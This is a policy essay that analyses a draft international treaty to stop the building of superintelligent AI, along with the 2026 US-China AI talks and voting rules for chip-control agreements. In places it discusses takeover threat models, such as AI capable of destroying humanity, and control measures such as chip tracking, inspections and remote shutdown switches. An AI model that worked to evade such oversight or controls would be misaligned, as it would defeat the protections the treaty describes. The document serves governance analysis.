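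Market-access conditions let a coalition influence developers outside it. The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere that sell AI models in the EU. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations generally have to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. A Chinese company has to comply if it wants European customers, but not if it sells only at home, and the Act doesn't cover military systems. A coalition can also delay its own rules without any outside veto, as the EU did in 2026 when it postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months.

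### What fails if a leading developer stays out

A limit on training needs the rival's agreement because a single unrestricted developer can defeat it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

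The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. A draft treaty by MIRI researchers defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, and each would have a veto.

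The draft sets limits by the number of operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | The developer discloses its code and data and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors must both agree |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical or self-driving systems |
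| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses serious risks. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above that threshold, including DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. People could keep using those models but couldn't train them much further.

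Verification would start with the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities it had declared to the coalition. It would register the chips' location and serial numbers, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

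Training times explain the figure of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations. At that speed, it would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A company with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the ban, but only very slowly.

Better training methods would undermine this calculation. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take 81 times fewer after four years, about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, or nine days on the same 16 chips. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence agencies. The draft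 argues that this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### How the draft treats states that refuse to join

Countries that join could get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and help with security, while those that refuse would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a government or company still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The draft would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, without requiring proof of intent.

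The draft's members would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building superintelligence, on the ground that even one would be too many. This goes much further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which parts of the draft are modelled. Parties to that treaty promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons.

Taiwan might be unable to sign, so one proposal is to copy its nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

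### Is such a treaty feasible?

Neither Washington nor Beijing wants this, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They offer the draft as a goal for when leaders become more worried. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade a government, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. But a government that thinks the chance is far below 10% would see mostly drawbacks. By Scher and colleagues' own account, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could leak sensitive information.

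The authors would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, as critics might also suggest, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Testing the finished model would be too late if the model itself were the danger. This is a good reason to limit computation instead, although the treaty then depends on the research ban. That ban is probably the hardest part to verify, because an idea for a better training method can stay in someone's notebook, while a data centre uses a lot of electricity and shows up on satellite images.

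Hidden chips are an easier problem. The proposal rules out voluntary declarations because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. It would instead combine sales records, electricity use, inspections and intelligence to find existing chips. This should work for clusters of thousands of chips and less well for small clusters, which is acceptable as long as small clusters stay too slow to matter.

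The draft also lets countries keep their chips, so a government could leave the treaty and start a large training run before others had time to respond. Destroying the chips would give the others years of warning, but it would also end the useful work that existing models do. The paper expresses optimism that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough, but it doesn't really show this, and it acknowledges that the draft may not strike the best balance.

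### Is it too coercive?

Enforcing the treaty against countries outside it could lead to serious conflict. The paper argues that anyone who built superintelligence would endanger everyone, that countries have intervened before to stop violations of arms treaties, and that a dispute process would reduce unnecessary action. Threatening enforcement is plausible against a small country that imports all its chips, but against a large nuclear power it could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to make less likely. So in practice the United States and China would each have to agree voluntarily, and coercion could only help with other countries.

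Many other countries would object to a treaty that let two countries decide who could own powerful chips. At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. The draft promises members access, which partly answers this complaint, but they would still depend on two governments' approval.

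A separate worry is coercion at home, since governments would track chips, monitor training and question researchers. The paper concedes that a government could abuse these powers, but argues that the alternative is worse because one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison is convincing only if superintelligence is reasonably close and someone could control it. If either is doubtful, the surveillance is the more certain danger.

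### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, and China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue. It was the first under Trump, but officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

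Trump was much less cooperative in public that week. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Xi said AI should always remain under human control.

After the Chinese and American leaders met in Washington, both governments published short texts on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

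Neither text defines an incident. Public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This exchange would partly make up for China's absence from the testing network.

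The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) doesn't explain its slightly different phrase either. Trump also warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). By "guardrails" he may have meant a few narrow precautions, or simply more talks.

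The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that someone launched the drone. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

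These contacts fit the classification fairly well. The two governments agreed on warnings and perhaps on exchanging test methods, which required them to give up little. Neither made a written promise that would stop it from training a larger model.

### Does withholding chips make a deal harder?

Allies could build common standards first and bring China in later, much as Downs and his co-authors recommended for reluctant states in general. This approach suits shared testing and incident reports, which are useful right away. It suits a training limit less well, because the limit would only slow the allies down until China joined. The allies could still prepare for a training limit by agreeing on test methods and learning to track chips.

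The main argument against the strategy is that the same allies are denying China chips, which could destroy the trust a later deal would need. According to Roytburg, Xi made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September. But the United States tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the dispute was still unresolved afterwards (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to limit training was another attempt to keep China behind.

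Cold War history suggests that a state can restrict a rival's access to technology and still reach agreements with it. CoCom restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union the whole time the superpowers were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, their first limits on missiles and the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In December 1987, months after the Toshiba scandal outraged Congress, they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. The 2026 talks also continued despite the chip controls. Scher and colleagues designed their draft for countries that don't trust each other, so it depends on inspections.

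The comparison is imperfect because the embargo and the arms treaties mostly dealt with different things. The Soviet Union could build all the missiles it wanted without Western machine tools, whereas an AI treaty would limit the use of the same chips that the United States is withholding.

This overlap creates at least two practical problems. A Chinese register of chip locations and serial numbers would reveal which chips had reached China illegally. China would be foolish to hand it over unless American officials promised not to use it to punish the buyers. Export controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, as Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) argue, and foreign governments would find it much harder to count chips from Chinese factories than chips from TSMC. But for now the controls keep the number of chips in China lower, so inspectors would have fewer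 to find.

The overlap could also make a bargain possible. A limit as low as 10<sup>24</sup> operations would erase most of the American advantage in training, since Chinese companies already have enough chips to reach it. The United States would then have less reason to withhold chips from monitored Chinese data centres, and China would get something valuable in return for accepting inspectors. The two governments made a similar trade in 2025, when the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries and China suspended its new rare earth rules.

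But American officials would have to want such a deal, and at present they are trying to preserve their lead. They also can't wait indefinitely to offer it, because access to foreign chips will be worth less to China as its own chips improve.

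## How can a new agreement avoid creating another veto?

Founders can stop any one member from blocking decisions by letting a large majority decide when consensus fails. They need to write this into the original text, because changing a consensus rule later takes consensus. Treaties on chemical weapons, shipping and the ozone layer work this way. But a voting rule can't make a state enforce a decision it voted against, and this matters more the larger that state's share of supply. The United States and China would also be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on limits to their own AI.

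### Founding members and admission

China has been able to keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for ten years because every member has to approve a new one. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem. Under its *Article VIII*, any state that joins the treaty automatically becomes a member of the body that runs it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Automatic membership suits an agreement on safety limits, whose supporters want every AI developer's government to join. An agreement to control supplies needs an admission test, because otherwise the state it targets could join and vote on the controls.

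World Trade Organization rules let a two-thirds majority of members approve a newcomer's terms, but in practice members still admit states by consensus, so the rule has done little to weaken vetoes. The founders of a new agreement could make it easier to admit members by vote if they set conditions that officials can check, such as whether the applicant makes an item on the agreement's control list and has written the whole list into its own law.

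Large suppliers will want more say than a newcomer with one small factory. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. Those states get a regular place on the Council, but each has only one vote.

### The decision rule

OPCW members first seek consensus on matters of substance. If they can't reach it, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying to broker agreement. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting decides. An objector therefore has a day to bargain before it risks being outvoted, rather than being able to hold out indefinitely as it could under a pure consensus rule.

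How a body counts abstentions also matters. The OPCW's full conference doesn't count them, so a state can let a decision pass without endorsing it. China did something similar when it stayed away from the final talks on India's nuclear exemption. The OPCW's Executive Council needs votes from two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, to make a decision, so abstaining there has the same effect as voting against.

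### Technical updates

Many changes to a chip control would be technical, such as adjusting a performance threshold. Founders can make these changes easier to pass than amendments to the treaty. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single negative vote defeats an amendment, but members can change the lists of chemicals despite an objection.

| Treaty | How a technical change passes | Who can stop it | Whom it binds |
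| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The Executive Council recommends it and nobody objects within 90 days; otherwise the conference decides | More than a third of those voting at the conference | All parties, after 180 days |
| Montreal Protocol | Consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and other countries | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group | All parties, after six months |
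| Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS) | Two-thirds of the parties voting in a committee adopt it, then a waiting period passes | More than a third of governments, or governments with at least half of world shipping tonnage | All parties except those that object |

The shipping method is called tacit acceptance, because silence counts as consent. The 1960 version of SOLAS required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment. According to the International Maritime Organization's guide *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances. Many governments had probably just not got round to accepting them. The 1974 version reversed the default, and amendments have since generally taken effect within 18 to 24 months. That is slow for rules on chips, but the founders of a new agreement could choose a shorter waiting period.

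The chemical weapons procedure had a difficult test in 2019, a year after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals to the strictest list. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, proposed adding five. CBW Events, a project that follows these talks, reports that the Executive Council adopted the Western proposal in January but did not adopt the Russian one in February. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both went to the full conference.

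That November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in a few seconds, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). Russia presumably knew that it could lose a vote on the Western proposal, and it also got its own proposal adopted.

The Montreal Protocol goes furthest in binding states that vote no. Its adjustments apply to every party, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Under the treaty text published by Japan's trade ministry (METI), the parties may vote only as a last resort, and they have apparently never needed to.

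Under the original 1987 voting rule, a two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured rich countries. A text from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) records that the parties replaced that test in 1990 with the two separate majorities. Either group of countries can now block a change, but no single country can.

The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* scheduled a cut in CFCs to half of 1986 levels. The cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. An AI agreement could schedule yearly reductions in a training threshold in the same way, so an objector would have to win a vote to stop the next reduction.

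These procedures all depend on agreement about what counts as technical. Montreal's parties can't use an adjustment to control a new chemical, for example. They need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. IMO members had a similar argument in 2025 over a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. Supporters wanted to add the charge to an existing pollution treaty by tacit acceptance. Several states thought an economic measure went beyond that treaty's scope, and many wanted governments to accept it explicitly, according to the shipowners' association BIMCO (2025). In an AI agreement, changing the threshold for a chip already on the list would clearly be technical, but extending the list to cloud services probably would not.

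### Entry into force

Some treaties let a single state block them from taking effect. The nuclear test ban takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Negotiators chose states that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia wanted a rule that would cover India, which objected to being included.

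Thirty years later the treaty has 179 parties but is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia, the ninth state, revoked its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, the Arms Control Association reports. The rule therefore lets each holdout cite the others to justify not ratifying.

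A network already monitors for nuclear explosions, but inspectors can't demand access to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. The parties can't amend the ratification rule before then either, because the amendment procedure takes effect only when the treaty does.

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, which could come from any states. Hungary's ratification in October 1996 was the 65th and set the start date at 29 April 1997. The United States ratified four days before then, partly because it would otherwise have had no say in setting up the OPCW. Russia followed in November. The fixed start date put pressure on states that had not yet ratified, whereas holdouts from the test ban lose little by waiting.

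If an AI agreement needed only 65 ratifications to enter into force, all 65 could come from countries that make no chips. SOLAS, the maritime safety treaty, dealt with a similar problem by requiring ratification by 25 states that together had at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, according to the text on i-law, a legal database.

A ratification threshold based on countries' shares of emissions or production can give one country a veto even if the agreement doesn't name that country. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for at least 55% of industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States (36%) refused to ratify, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia (17%). Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Taiwan's factories make about 90% of the most advanced processors,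 so an agreement with a threshold above about 10% of their production couldn't take effect without Taiwan.

### Suspension

OPCW members can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds vote, though they can't expel it. They first did so in April 2021, after investigators had found the Syrian air force responsible for chemical attacks in 2017. The vote was 87 to 15, with Russia and China against. Syria lost its rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the organisation (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). It still had to obey the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the decision had required consensus, Russia could have blocked the suspension.

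The suspension came four years after the attacks, and there is little sign that it changed President Assad's policy. But the suspension was easy to reverse once he had fallen. In November 2025 the conference authorised the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights (OPCW, 2025), and the Council did so by consensus in July 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The OPCW also has a penalty that takes effect without a vote. A member whose unpaid dues reach two full years' contributions loses its vote, unless the conference decides that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. A group of chip suppliers could likewise suspend the vote of any member that misses a deadline for putting a new control into law. Anyone could check whether a member had done so by reading its published laws, so members wouldn't have to agree that a violation had occurred. Poor enforcement is harder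 to prove and would still need a decision by the members.

### Exit

A party can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A party to the Montreal Protocol must wait four years after taking on its obligations and then give a year's notice. These delays give the other members time to respond, but they don't stop a determined state from leaving. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

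The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and either move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the treaty's council approves or permanently disable them. According to the draft's commentary, this goes beyond known precedents. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, so the commentary also mentions switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's clusters.

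The simplest way to deter members from leaving a supply agreement is to make those that leave apply for licences again when they buy from the remaining members. This would matter to a toolmaker that relies on American parts, but much less to one that has replaced them.

### The draft superintelligence agreement's vetoes

The draft's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions by the technical body that maintains the training limits. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the Council alone would decide on them.

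Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve changes, and that it wouldn't work without both powers anyway. They add that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The two governments would also have their own reasons to demand a veto, since the agreement would put foreign inspectors in their data centres and limit a technology their armed forces want. Neither would want the other's allies voting on those terms. The great powers insisted on vetoes in the UN Security Council in 1945 for much the same reason.

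The arrangement would make cheating harder to investigate. A "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site would need the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft bases these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it.

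The draft partly makes up for this by having each power also use its own intelligence services to check compliance. It also lets a state act against a suspected superintelligence project, if necessary by sabotage or military force, without the Council's prior approval. A veto would therefore block the peaceful way of settling a suspicion while still allowing states to use force, which could make a crisis more dangerous.

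Deadlock would also weaken the limits over time. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year despite the draft's research ban, after two years of deadlock developers could stay within the old limit and train a model that would have needed nine times as much computation when the deadlock began.

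The two governments could reduce this drawback and still keep their vetoes over permanent changes. For example, an emergency limit could stay in force until both agreed to lift it. They would have to trust the director not to favour one side. They would appoint the director jointly, but both would also have to agree to remove a biased one.

The draft allows the Council to add members, and each new member would get the same veto. If the Council admitted Britain, France and India to seem more representative, it could find it much harder to agree.

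### A worked example: ten suppliers and one objection

In this invented example, ten states make all the world's AI chips. State A has 40% of the supply, B has 20%, C 12%, D 8%, E 6%, F 5%, G 4%, H 3%, and I and J have 1% each. Nine of the states want to add a new kind of chip to the group's control list, and one objects. The table shows how much of the supply the new entry would cover.

| Rule | J objects (1%) | B objects (20%) | A objects (40%) |
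| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds of states, binding on all | 100%, or 99% if J ignores it | 100%, or 80% if B ignores it | 100%, or 60% if A ignores it |
| States with two-thirds of supply, binding on all | 100%, or 99% if J ignores it | 100%, or 80% if B ignores it | 0%, because the vote fails |
| Majority of states, with an opt-out | 99% | 80% | 60% |

Under consensus, J can block the update as easily as A can, even though J has only 1% of the supply. If J blocked it, the other nine could still adopt national controls, but they would have no common entry. Weighting votes by supply removes J's veto but leaves A with one, because the nine besides A hold only 60%. Founders would also have to decide which supply to count. The United States would have the most weight if they counted chip design, Taiwan if they counted manufacturing, and the Netherlands if they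 counted lithography.

None of these figures includes backfill. If A opted out and then replaced half of what the others refused to sell, effective coverage would fall from 60% to 30%.

A state that loses a binding vote can also leave the group, which weakens the older controls too. Suppose the list already has ten entries that every member enforces, each as valuable as the new one. Each entry scores one point for every percentage point of supply it covers.

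| What happens when A objects | Ten old entries | New entry | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus, so the update fails | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A opts out | 1,000 | 60 | 1,060 |
| Binding vote, and A complies | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Binding vote, and A leaves | 600 | 60 | 660 |

The binding vote can produce either the best or the worst result. If A can only comply or leave, the binding vote does better on average than the opt-out only when A's chance of complying is above about 91%, and better than consensus when that chance is above about 77%. Outvoting J is much safer because the total would still be 1,089 if J left.

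The comparison changes if A objects repeatedly. After seven blocked updates, a consensus group would still score 1,000. A group that had outvoted A the first time and lost it would score 1,020, because it would have 17 entries that each covered 60% of the supply. The majority is worse off if it loses a large supplier over one entry, but it may be better off without a supplier that blocks every update.

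### When should members outvote a supplier?

Majority voting also doesn't stop a powerful state from pressuring the voters. Each of the IMO's 176 members has one vote. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) reports that 63 of them endorsed the charge on ships' emissions in April 2025, even though the United States had threatened "reciprocal measures". The United States and Saudi Arabia then proposed requiring explicit acceptance, which would have made the charge harder to bring into force, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*.

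That October, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Adopting the charge required a two-thirds majority, but postponing the decision required only a simple majority. Even if supporters had won, states with more than half of registered tonnage could have overturned the result by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*.

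IMO members put off the decision again on 4 December 2026. American officials had reportedly threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from supporting states, and critics now expect no rules before 2030, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most countries backed the core design. Still, the United States needed help from Saudi Arabia, other oil producers and states with large ship registries to delay the plan. Under a consensus rule, it could have stopped the plan alone in April 2025.

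For a chip control, majority adoption with an opt-out looks like the best starting point, because it lets most suppliers act quickly without driving a large one out. Members could add the SOLAS limits, so that an update fails if more than a third of them object, or if suppliers with at least half of the supply do. In the example, A couldn't stop an update alone, but A and C together could.

If one member opts out and sells what the others refuse to sell, the others lose customers and may opt out too. A member that opts out should therefore have to announce it publicly and still follow a no-undercut rule.

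An opt-out would not work for a limit on AI training, because a single leading developer could defeat the limit. Outvoting the United States or China would be no better if the outvoted country then left. An agreement to limit training probably has to give both countries a veto, so its drafters should concentrate on making the stricter rule apply while the two disagree.
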